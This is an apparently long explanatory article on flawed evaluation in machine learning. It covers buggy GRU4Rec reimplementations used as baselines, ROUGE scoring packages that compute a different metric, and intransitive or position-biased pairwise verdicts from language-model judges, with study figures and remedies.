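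GRU4REC-pytorch, one of the more popular reimplementations, computes the cross-entropy loss incorrectly. The original GRU4Rec selects the scores of the clicked item and the negatives, then applies the softmax to them. GRU4REC-pytorch applies the softmax to the scores of the whole catalog, selects the sampled items, and then applies the softmax again.

Suppose a shop has 37,483 items, as in one of the datasets in the 2015 paper, and the program compares the clicked item with 31 negatives. Before training, all scores are equal. In the original, the derivative of the loss with respect to the clicked item's score is 1/32 − 1, or about −0.97. In GRU4REC-pytorch, the first softmax turns every score into 1/37,483, and the derivative is smaller by the same factor, about −0.000026. Optimizers that rescale gradients can offset part of this, but Hidasi and Czapp still found that the model learned slowly.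 The loss also can't approach zero, because even if the first softmax gives the clicked item a probability of 1, the second reduces it to e/(e + 31), or 8%.

GRU4Rec_Tensorflow sets up its optimizer, Adagrad, incorrectly. Adagrad divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running sum of its squared gradients. The sum should start near zero, so that a first gradient of 0.01 produces a full step (0.01/√0.0001 = 1). GRU4Rec_Tensorflow starts it at a large value. A starting value of 0.1, for example, would reduce that first step to 3% of its full size. Real gradients eventually outweigh the starting value, but that takes a lot of data. This probably explains why fixing the training code raised accuracy about tenfold on a dataset with 0.8 million training clicks but by only a fifth on one with 29 million. The same fixes also removed a gradual reduction in the learning rate and made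 the batch size adjustable, so the starting value may not account for the whole gain.

The third bug probably did little harm, though it looks serious. The original checks after every click which sessions have ended and resets only their hidden states. GRU4REC-pytorch and KerasGRU4Rec update their list of ended sessions only when another session ends. Until then, they keep resetting the hidden state of the session that replaced the ended one. But with dozens of short sessions processed in parallel, one ends at almost every step, so the list is rarely out of date. When Hidasi and Czapp corrected this bug and one other in KerasGRU4Rec, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on every dataset.

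### Accuracy and training time

Hidasi and Czapp tested the five versions on public click data from online shops. The table shows recall for models trained with the cross-entropy loss. Recall is the percentage of test clicks for which the correct item was among the top 20 recommendations. Where there are two figures, the first is for the published code with repairs only to the faults that stopped it from working properly at all, and the second is for the code after the most thorough fixes. Hidasi and Czapp did not add missing features.

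| Dataset | Official | GRU4REC-pytorch | Torch-GRU4Rec | GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | KerasGRU4Rec | Recpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoochoose | 68.0 | 11.7 → 42.7 | 66.7 | 38.6 → 46.1 | 63.9 → 67.7 | 62.1 → 63.8 |
| Rees46 | 52.9 | 10.3 → 19.9 | 46.9 | 20.7 → 27.0 | 46.1 → 49.8 | 44.1 → 43.9 |
| Coveo | 29.5 | 6.3 → 18.1 | 28.4 | 3.8 → 19.5 | 27.4 → 28.3 | 23.4 → 23.1 |
| RetailRocket | 49.5 | 6.2 → 28.1 | 38.3 | 4.4 → 33.9 | 31.5 → 39.6 | 24.4 → 28.7 |
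| Diginetica | 48.7 | 4.6 → 28.6 | 42.5 | 2.8 → 30.1 | 39.2 → 38.7 | 32.8 → 33.0 |

With BPR-max, which GRU4REC-pytorch programmed with the wrong formula, that version's recall on Yoochoose was 0.9%, compared with 68.0% for the official code.

The unofficial versions were also slower. The next table gives the official program's time for one pass through the training data, again with cross-entropy, and how many times longer each published version took. Hidasi and Czapp did not report times after the fixes.

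| Dataset | Official | GRU4REC-pytorch | Torch-GRU4Rec | GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | KerasGRU4Rec | Recpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoochoose | 452 s | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 30 | 30 |
| Rees46 | 367 s | 21 | 20 | 6.5 | 336 | 134 |
| Coveo | 37 s | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 18 |
| RetailRocket | 2.8 s | 3.6 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 99 | 44 |
| Diginetica | 4.5 s | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 80 | 26 |

On Rees46, one pass with KerasGRU4Rec takes 34 hours, so the usual ten passes would take two weeks. Newer deep-learning libraries account for only part of the slowdown, since Hidasi and Czapp's own PyTorch version took 1.7 times as long as the Theano program on the same dataset.

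### Re-running a comparison with a faulty baseline

Suppose a new method has a recall of 40% on RetailRocket, and its paper uses Recpack's version of GRU4Rec as the baseline. That version has a recall of 24.4%, so the paper reports an improvement of nearly two-thirds. Anyone who re-runs the code will get both numbers and conclude that the new method is better. More random seeds or a significance test would only make the result look more reliable. But the official GRU4Rec has a recall of 49.5%, so the new method is worse.

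A recall of 0.9% should make a researcher suspicious, but 24.4% looks like the score of an older method that newer ones outperform. Researchers also have little reason to investigate a baseline that their own method beats.

Nobody knows how many published comparisons this affects, because most papers don't state which version of a baseline they used. *iAgent* (2025), which places a language-model agent between users and a recommender, does, and links to GRU4REC-pytorch. This doesn't prove that the comparison is wrong, since the team may have fixed the code before using it.

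A property test for a GRU4Rec reimplementation takes little effort. The official page lists the best settings and expected scores for each dataset, and training on RetailRocket takes 78 seconds with the official code. Hidasi and Czapp recommend comparing accuracy on several datasets with several settings, as well as comparing the recommendation lists.

### Objections to the study

Hidasi designed GRU4Rec and requires a license for its commercial use, so he has an interest in showing that the official version is better. But anyone can confirm the main bugs, such as applying the softmax twice, by reading the code. Others also agree that the extra features matter. *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018), by independent researchers, counts the loss functions and session-parallel batches among GRU4Rec's key innovations.

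A more serious weakness is that Hidasi and Czapp tuned the learning rate, batch size and other settings on the complete official version, with 200 trials per dataset, and then used the same settings for the unofficial versions. Tuning a faulty version separately might improve its results, so some of the losses in the table are probably overstated.

A reimplementation may also reasonably simplify the original, especially if it aims to reproduce the 2015 version. To separate simplification from error, Hidasi and Czapp switched off features in the official code until it matched each unofficial version. On Yoochoose, matching GRU4REC-pytorch's features lowered the official recall from 68.0% to 45.8%. The published GRU4REC-pytorch scored 11.7%, so missing features account for about 22 points of the loss and errors for the other 34. For Torch-GRU4Rec, errors and small differences caused a median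 loss of only 1.3%, and Hidasi and Czapp call it a competent attempt. A simplified version can be a fair baseline if researchers state what they left out, but a table row labeled only "GRU4Rec" doesn't include that information.

### Other recommenders

Weak baselines were a known problem before this study. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress*, examined 18 neural recommenders and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple, well-tuned methods beat six of the seven. The original baselines were weak mostly because they were poorly tuned, not because they were reimplemented incorrectly.

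Later work found differences between implementations of the same recommender. *Revisiting BPR* (2024) compared open-source versions of BPR, an older method that learns to rank items from pairs, with a trusted version by BPR's original authors. On film ratings from Netflix, the versions in the Cornac and Elliot libraries came close to the trusted version's accuracy. Others were less accurate, and those in RecBole and LightFM were unstable. *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit* (2024) found that two versions of a simple method scored differently because the libraries calculated the accuracy measure differently and only RecBole discarded all but the most similar items. When both were made the same, the scores were nearly identical.

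*A Reproducible Analysis of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that its own versions of GRU4Rec and two newer methods, SASRec and BERT4Rec, all outperformed RecBole's. With the paper's code, SASRec did not consistently beat GRU4Rec. However, the comparison with RecBole used only one set of film ratings, and Hidasi argues on his code page that ratings reveal little about methods that depend on the order of clicks.

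Official code isn't always the best reference. Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, found that the original BERT4Rec code stops training much too early with its default settings and may need up to 30 times more training. A researcher who followed the advice to use official code but kept the defaults would still have had a weak baseline.

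Correcting the baseline can shrink a published advantage without removing it. D'Ercoli, Di Teodoro and Siciliano (2025), in *A Systematic Replicability and Comparative Study of BSARec and SASRec*, rebuilt SASRec and its successor BSARec on common code. BSARec was still better, but by less than originally reported. *A Systematic Reproducibility Study of BSARec for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) found that other baselines beat BSARec on Yelp reviews, contrary to the original paper, though differences in hardware or random seeds may partly explain this.

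*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) observes that major libraries can give significantly different results for the same algorithm even with matching settings. Libraries also differ in defaults such as sampling strategies and metric calculations, and these defaults sometimes change scores by more than a new method's claimed improvement over its baselines.

### Repairs since 2023

Hidasi and Czapp released complete PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of GRU4Rec, which they checked against the original. Researchers therefore no longer need Theano to use it, although the new versions run 1.5 to 4 times slower.

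The faulty versions have changed less. As of August 2024, GRU4REC-pytorch had not changed since September 2021, two years before the study, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In 2026, Microsoft's Recommenders still fed item categories into its "GRU4Rec" and combined the hidden state with each item's embedding before scoring, while citing the original paper.

Cornac now includes a version with BPR-max and a correction for sampling bias that all the versions in the study lacked. These features don't rule out bugs. Hidasi warns on his code page that the other unofficial versions found since the study are "no better", but he doesn't name them.

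## Scoring software that computes a different metric: ROUGE

A comparison can also be wrong even if every method in it ran correctly, because the scoring program may compute something other than the metric named in the table. This has happened on a large scale with ROUGE, the usual score for automatic summaries. In 2021, every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022).

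### Counting shared words

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference, usually a human-written summary. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* in 2004 as a substitute for human judges, who would have needed more than 3,000 hours for even a simple large-scale evaluation.

ROUGE-1 counts single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words or pairs that also occur in the summary. Precision (P) is the share of the summary's words or pairs that also occur in the reference. The two combine into

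F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R),

where a β above 1 gives recall more weight. Most papers now report F1, which sets β to 1.

Suppose the summary is "the cat sat" and the reference is "the cats sat". Two of the three words match, so ROUGE-1 is 2/3. No pair of adjacent words matches, so ROUGE-2 is zero. Many researchers first apply *stemming*, which strips word endings. "Cats" then becomes "cat", and both scores rise to 1.

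ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman." The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 3/4, while "the gunman kill police" shares two and scores 2/4. For longer summaries, the program compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the summary and combines the matches, so it needs the sentence boundaries.

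### What papers report about their scores

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) collected papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and from five other machine learning conferences. Of the 100,582 papers with readable text, 2,834 computed ROUGE scores. Grusky used an index of research code to find 831 code repositories for these papers.

Grusky counted a score as reproducible if the paper named its ROUGE package and settings, named a package that has no settings, or came with complete scoring code. Only 20% of the papers qualified. A third released some code, but only 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation, and 5% listed their ROUGE settings.

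Grusky compares the 20% with the 39% of psychology studies that held up in a well-known replication project, but the two figures measure different things. The psychologists reran the experiments, while Grusky ran none of the papers' code and checked only whether the papers gave enough information to try.

Only 35% of the papers named a ROUGE package. Of those, 76% (755 papers) named one with scoring errors. If the papers that named no package used faulty ones at the same rate, more than 2,000 papers in total used a faulty package.

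### Checking packages against the original program

Lin's own program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is a Perl script from 2005 that is awkward to use from modern code. So other programmers wrote wrappers that run it behind a simpler interface, or rewrote the metric from scratch.

Grusky tested 17 of these packages on summaries of about 13,000 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. The summaries came from Lead-3, a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. Only one package matched ROUGE-1.5.5 on both the score for every summary and the overall average. For each of the four most cited faulty packages, the table shows the share of summaries it scored differently from ROUGE-1.5.5.

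| Package | Papers citing it | Without stemming (ROUGE-1, 2, L) | With stemming (ROUGE-1, 2, L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's captioning package | 221 | ROUGE-L only: 100% | Not offered |
| Google's rouge-score | 183 | 0%, 0%, 97% | 14%, 6%, 98% |
| pyrouge | 125 | 46%, 28%, 56% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| rouge | 70 | 98%, 96%, 100% | Not offered |

The only fault found in pyrouge is that it always applies stemming, so researchers who wanted stemming got correct scores. The 76% therefore doesn't mean that 76% of the scores are wrong. Google's package has two versions of ROUGE-L. *rouge-score 0.1.2* explains that `rougeL` ignores line breaks and `rougeLsum` treats them as sentence boundaries. Lin's paper defines both versions, but the original program reports the one that `rougeLsum` computes. Without stemming, `rougeLsum` matched the original on every summary. Grusky calls the Google package "obviously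 incorrect", which is fair for its stemming but harsh for `rougeL`, because the documentation explains how it treats line breaks.

The test also treats the Perl program as the definition of ROUGE, even where the program may depart from the paper. Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, compared a new Java version with the Perl program and found that the Perl program seemed to add 1 to all counts for word pairs and longer sequences. Ganesan decided not to copy this, but that can't explain why the Java version also differed from the Perl program on over 90% of the ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words.

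### How far the defects move a score

Microsoft's package, which most image-captioning research uses, sets β to 1.2 instead of 1. Grusky concludes from the package's version history that a programmer confused two settings of the original program and took the 1.2 from ROUGE-W, a variant that favors unbroken matches. A comment in the code attributes the value to a discussion with "Hovy", presumably Lin's earlier co-author, so the change may have been deliberate.

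A second defect concerns sentence boundaries. Suppose the reference is "The dog barked. The cat slept." and the summary has the same two sentences in the opposite order. ROUGE-L is 6/6 if the program keeps the boundaries and matches each sentence separately, but 3/6 if it treats each text as one sequence of six words, because only three words then match in order. files2rouge discards the dataset's sentence boundaries and instead splits the text at every period, which wrongly breaks sentences at abbreviations and decimal points.

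Grusky measured such effects by scoring Lead-3 with the original program and changing one setting at a time. The last row gives the average gap between the five best models on the same dataset.

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words such as "the" | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Set β to 1.2 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
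| Split sentences at periods | 0 | 0 | −3.44 |
| Ignore sentence boundaries | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| *Average gap between leading models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Every change in the table moves the scores it affects by more than the typical lead of one top model over the next.

The most extreme defect is in a different package that is also called pyrouge. It treats every character as a word, which inflates the scores because any two English texts share most of their letters. The package raised Lead-3's ROUGE-1 from 40.34 to 73.89, while the best real model in Grusky's comparison scored 47.78. Because the package is a wrapper around the official program, a researcher could truthfully say that the score came from that program.

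*CiteBench* (Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2022) tested programs that write the sentences in which one paper describes another. Replacing Hugging Face's version of ROUGE with files2rouge raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because files2rouge applies stemming by default. On the dataset whose creators had used files2rouge, the best model scored 16.5 in ROUGE-L and the simplest baseline, which copies three sentences, scored 13.3. That gap is about as large as the change from switching packages.

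### Missing settings, mixed settings and wrong labels

If a paper reports only a ROUGE-1 of 43.57, nobody can recompute the score with confidence, even if they have the summaries. Missing details elsewhere in the evaluation also make scores hard to reproduce. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) could reproduce only one published result to within 0.5 ROUGE points, although the trained models were public. It also found that papers rarely described how they had filtered the data.

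Two scores can also be correct but not comparable. BART and PEGASUS, two language models from 2020, have published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17 on CNN/Daily Mail. The PEGASUS team applied stemming and the BART team apparently didn't. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raised the Lead-3 baseline's, BART would score about 45.8 and also lead PEGASUS on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The BART team seems to have used files2rouge before August 2020, when the package began to apply stemming by default, so the same command now gives a different score.

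A re-run is least useful when it reproduces the published score exactly but the score is not the metric named in the column heading. Anyone who repeats a captioning evaluation with Microsoft's package will get the published number, with β still at 1.2. Such a paper even counts as reproducible in Grusky's review, because naming a package that has no settings is enough. The review lists two such packages, Microsoft's and an older one from Google, and both compute ROUGE incorrectly. An evaluator can test a package in minutes by comparing its scores on a few summaries with those from ROUGE-1.5.5.

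Faulty scoring can affect training too. *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018) describes a summarizer trained to maximize ROUGE scores from a Python library. The competition it was entered in scored summaries with the Perl program instead. The Python scores were generally lower, and the library offered only one of the two ROUGE variants the competition used.

### When a shared error preserves the ranking

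An error in the scoring program does not change the ranking of systems if a higher true score always means a higher faulty score, and if every row of the table comes from the same version of the program with the same settings. For example, early versions of several packages swapped the summary and the reference, which exchanges precision and recall but leaves the F1 for single words unchanged. An error that added 1.3 points to every system's score would not change the ranking either.

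The wrong β does not meet the first condition, because it helps systems with high recall and hurts those with high precision. Suppose two systems have the following results:

| System | Precision | Recall | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long summaries | 35% | 50% | 41.2 | 42.5 |
| Short summaries | 48% | 37% | 41.8 | 40.8 |

The same program scores both systems, and the error reverses their ranking. Ignoring sentence boundaries can also reverse the ranking, because it penalizes a system that presents the right facts in a different order from the reference.

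The second condition often fails because researchers copy scores from earlier papers instead of recomputing them. Errors then differ between rows of the results table, as they do with faulty reimplementations of competing methods.

The reply is most convincing for image captions, where nearly everyone uses Microsoft's package. Lin's formula leaves β open, so a table in which every score uses β = 1.2 is consistent, though its version of ROUGE-L is slightly unusual. Readers would only need to know which version it is.

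No one knows how often these errors have changed a published ranking. Grusky measured their effect on only one system, Lead-3, so the results show how much a score can change but not whether the errors change competing systems' scores by similar amounts. Researchers who kept their systems' summaries could check by rescoring them with the original program.

### ROUGE since the review

The packages seem to have changed little. The package index still lists version 0.1.2 of Google's rouge-score, the one that Grusky tested. GitHub's *Issues* page for the `rouge` package lists an open report from March 2023 that the code disagrees with the paper's formula. Hugging Face has adopted Google's version for its evaluation library, as *Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (2023) notes. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* page says that its own function should imitate rouge-score, which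 is itself a copy.

Some researchers have become more careful. The dialogue study names three ROUGE packages in common use and reports its main results with two of them. It says that one of the three, py-rouge, gives the same results as the Perl program, although Grusky found differences on 4% of summaries.

Reporting was still poor in 2023. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from that year and found that 62.6% of those using ROUGE gave no implementation details. In the earlier review, a similar share (65%) named no package. That review appeared in July 2023, probably after most of these papers were written, so the comparison can't show whether it had any effect.

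ROUGE remains common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. ROUGE appeared 1,838 times, about twice as often as BERTScore, a newer metric that compares meanings with a neural network. The two still dominate the automatic evaluation of summaries. *References Matter* (2025) lists simplicity, low cost and reproducibility among the reasons metrics of this kind stay popular.

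Even when software computes it correctly, ROUGE is not a good measure of everything researchers use it for. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a name or number wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping ROUGE as a basic check of how much content a summary covers and adding other metrics for consistency and factual accuracy.

Many researchers now ask a language model to judge the text instead. Of the 2025 text-generation papers that Yang and colleagues analyzed, 46% used a language model as a judge and 43% used human judges. Over the whole period they studied, only 37% of the papers that used a language model as a judge checked its judgments against human ones.

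## Rankings built from pairwise judgments that contain cycles

A language model can judge summaries by comparing two at a time and picking the better one. A program then combines many of these judgments into a ranking. If the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking agrees with all three judgments. The program still outputs a ranking, and re-running it produces the same one.

### From verdicts to a ranking

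Comparing two items at a time keeps each judgment simple and each prompt short. Developers use pairwise comparisons to rank chatbots and search results, and researchers have tested them for deciding which patient a hospital should see first. Several methods can turn these judgments into a ranking.

- A benchmark can compare every system with one fixed baseline and rank the systems by how often they win.
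- A search engine can run a sorting algorithm that calls the judge whenever it needs to compare two documents. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, but a sorting algorithm called heapsort needs only about 970 comparisons.
- A leaderboard can collect comparisons among all the systems and fit a statistical model that gives each one a strength.

These methods assume that the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They also assume that the verdict doesn't depend on which item the judge sees first.

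### A cycle of three items

Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each new item up the list until it meets one that beats it. If it sorts A, B and C in that order using the cyclic judge, B loses to A and stays below A, then C loses to B and stays below B. The output is A, B, C. The program never compares C with A, because if the judgments were transitive, A would be certain to beat C.

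If the input order is B, C, A or C, A, B, the output keeps that order, so any of the three items can come first. Shuffling the input file would expose this problem, but with a deterministic judge and an unchanged file, every re-run returns the same ranking.

The usual statistical model, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives each item i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

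Fitting the model means choosing the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. At those strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose the judge compares each pair 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 90 times each. Every item wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the model fits three equal strengths and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. A judge who found the items equally good and split every pair evenly would produce the same fit, so the strengths alone don't show whether the judge was indifferent or strongly inconsistent. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, warn that fitting such a model to data with many cycles can distort the ranking.

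### How often model judges contradict themselves

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 Guardian science articles at equal length. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries in the prompt. The table shows how often swapping the summaries reversed the verdict, how many of the 800 possible triples (three summaries of one article) had stable verdicts for all three pairs, and how many of those triples formed a cycle.

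| Judge | Position of article | Reversed verdicts | Stable triples | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0% | 321 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9% | 161 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1% | 315 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6% | 127 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2% | 352 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7% | 365 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2% | 117 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7% | 274 | 2 |

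The reversals followed a pattern, with the judge favoring the summary next to the article in seven of the eight settings. Cycles were rare among the triples whose judgments stayed the same in both orders, but in every setting these were fewer than half of the triples.

Cycles are more common when each pair gets only one verdict. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. They presented each pair in a random order and measured the cycles with the *coefficient of consistency*, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940. If item i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples among n items is

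T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2,

and the coefficient is

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max is the largest number of cyclic triples possible with n items. In the three-item cycle, every item wins once, so T = 1 − 0 = 1 and ζ = 0. If the items instead win two, one and no comparisons, T = 1 − 1 = 0 and ζ = 1.

The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. In a large set, at most a quarter of the triples can be cyclic, so these values mean that about 2% to 5% were cyclic. If the judge had tossed a coin for each pair, about 25% would be cyclic.

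Pokharel and colleagues also ran the procedure twice, each time on a fresh random sample of 40% of the pairs, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. For families seeking housing, Qwen had the most cycles of the three models (ζ = 0.79) but the most repeatable rankings (τ = 0.93), while Llama had the fewest cycles (ζ = 0.87) and the least repeatable rankings (τ = 0.88). Qwen had the highest τ on all four datasets and the lowest ζ on three, although the three models' τ values for emergency patients were almost identical. Choosing the model with the most repeatable rankings would usually have meant choosing the one with the most cycles.

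A low average rate of cycles can hide individual articles with many of them. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles for coherence. On average only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but a third to a half of the articles had at least one cycle. Even a low rate will produce a cycle for many articles, because eight summaries form 56 triples. The worst article is more troubling, since one judge produced 17 cycles on it, out of a maximum of 20.

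How often pairwise judgments violate transitivity depends on the judge and on how similar the items are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges on answers from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and on 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% in either case, and on over 96% of instructions at least one of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places.

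### Why near-ties may do little harm

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, September 2026) argues that such figures make judges look worse than they are, because the usual measures of consistency count all reversed verdicts equally, however close the two items are in strength. If two items differ in strength by Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two possible verdicts log-probabilities that differ by |Δ|. When Δ is 0.1, the stronger item should win 52.5% of the time, so a reversal is unsurprising, and over many comparisons such reversals mostly cancel out. When Δ is 4, the stronger item should win 98.2% of the time, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error.

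The test used six small judges on 200 school reading passages, ranked by ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, ranked by quality. Human ratings supplied the correct order. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the verdict reversed when the order changed. The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both collections. Most of the intransitivity consisted of triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A did not tie with C. These made up 3.6% to 29.3% of all triples.

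A triple in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C differ, need not be an error. If A is 0.6 grams heavier than B, and B is 0.6 grams heavier than C, a kitchen scale that can't detect differences below one gram will show A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but it will detect the 1.2-gram difference between A and C.

An inconsistent judge could also produce a reasonable ranking. On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%. Their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69. The table shows how well each measure predicted ranking accuracy across the 12 combinations of judge and collection.

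| Measure of the judge | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.56 |
| Consistency on pairs close in quality | 0.25 |
| Consistency on pairs far apart in quality | 0.90 |
| Share of intransitive triples | −0.61 |

Only the correlation for pairs far apart was statistically significant. Brocai and Becker conclude that the overall measures are too noisy for choosing a judge. With 12 data points, though, correlations of 0.56 and −0.61 could easily be real, so the results don't show that inconsistency is uninformative. The correlation for pairs far apart is strong partly because the same human ratings determine both which pairs are far apart and how accurate the ranking is. And someone who uses a model judge usually has no human ratings to identify those pairs.

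Other studies also suggest that most contradictions disappear when judgments are combined. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. In *Game Arena* (2026), a tournament in which eight language models played games against one another, random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each, but the full data contained none, and three ranking methods gave the same order. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between patients. For each model, the patient profile that beat every other one head to head also came first in the original ranking, although for three models the lower places depended on the ranking method.

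Pokharel and colleagues reject the near-tie explanation for the cycles in their data, but their evidence doesn't rule it out. They prove that in a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths, cycles form almost only among neighbors, so the share of cyclic triples falls in proportion to 1/n² as the number of items, n, grows. In their data the share stayed constant. But they varied n by drawing random subsets of the same people. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the expected share would have stayed constant whatever caused the cycles. Their proof also keeps the gap between neighbors fixed, whereas adding more people from the same population narrows that gap.

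### When contradictions change the top places

Near-ties are harmless only if the ranking method averages over many comparisons, which a sorting algorithm does not do. In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2024) had language models re-rank the top 100 passages a search engine found for each of 43 queries, and treated reversed verdicts as ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, fewer than 3% of triples were inconsistent, and almost all of those involved ties.

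These few were enough to badly degrade some rankings made with bubblesort, which compares neighboring items and swaps them if the lower one wins. Suppose C is clearly better than A, but the judge ties B with both. If the list starts as A, B, C, each pair of neighbors is tied, so nothing moves and C stays last. To create a hard starting order, Zeng and colleagues reversed the ranking that GPT-4's verdicts on all pairs produced. With bubblesort, the quality of the top ten, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 72.0 when starting from the search engine's order and 39.6 when starting from the reversed ranking. With heapsort, which compares items from distant parts of the list, it fell only from 73.5 to 72.7.

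Such a bad starting order is unlikely in practice. GPT-4 with bubblesort averaged 69.9 across 100 different starting orders. In *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) started from a search engine's order and found that bubblesort, heapsort and quicksort produced rankings of similar quality on most datasets.

The choice of baseline can change a ranking even when there is no cycle. In the data from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models tie if the baseline is GPT-4o, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher if the baseline is Claude 3 Opus. Only four of the 20 chatbots kept the same rank with every choice of baseline. Some of these changes may be sampling noise, since neighboring chatbots often have nearly equal win rates.

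Near-ties matter most among the leaders, because most readers look at the top of a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. That study did not concern cycles, but it shows how few unreliable verdicts can change the winner. Brocai and Becker agree that close pairs will matter more on leaderboards whose leaders are nearly tied.

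Some cycles come from conflicting criteria, and more data will not remove them. Suppose the ranking of three models is A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on speed and C > A > B on brevity. Each criterion gives a consistent order, but A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as votes on models that had taken MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. When there is a cycle, the winner depends on how much weight each criterion gets. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's verdicts may also mix several coherent orderings, in which case its cycles would not be just noise.

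### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders and average the answers. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order. It slightly increased violations for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged answers were often close to 50–50.

Letting the judge answer "equal", with no other change, made verdicts less consistent in six of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested, because judges often said "equal" with the summaries in one order and picked a winner in the other. The option worked better when the judge rated one criterion at a time and first wrote an analysis of both summaries. Adding the analysis and the "equal" option to judging by criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, but judging by criterion without them was usually less consistent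 than simply asking for the better summary. The gain also came largely from judges declining to choose, as they answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner twice for only 9% to 29%.

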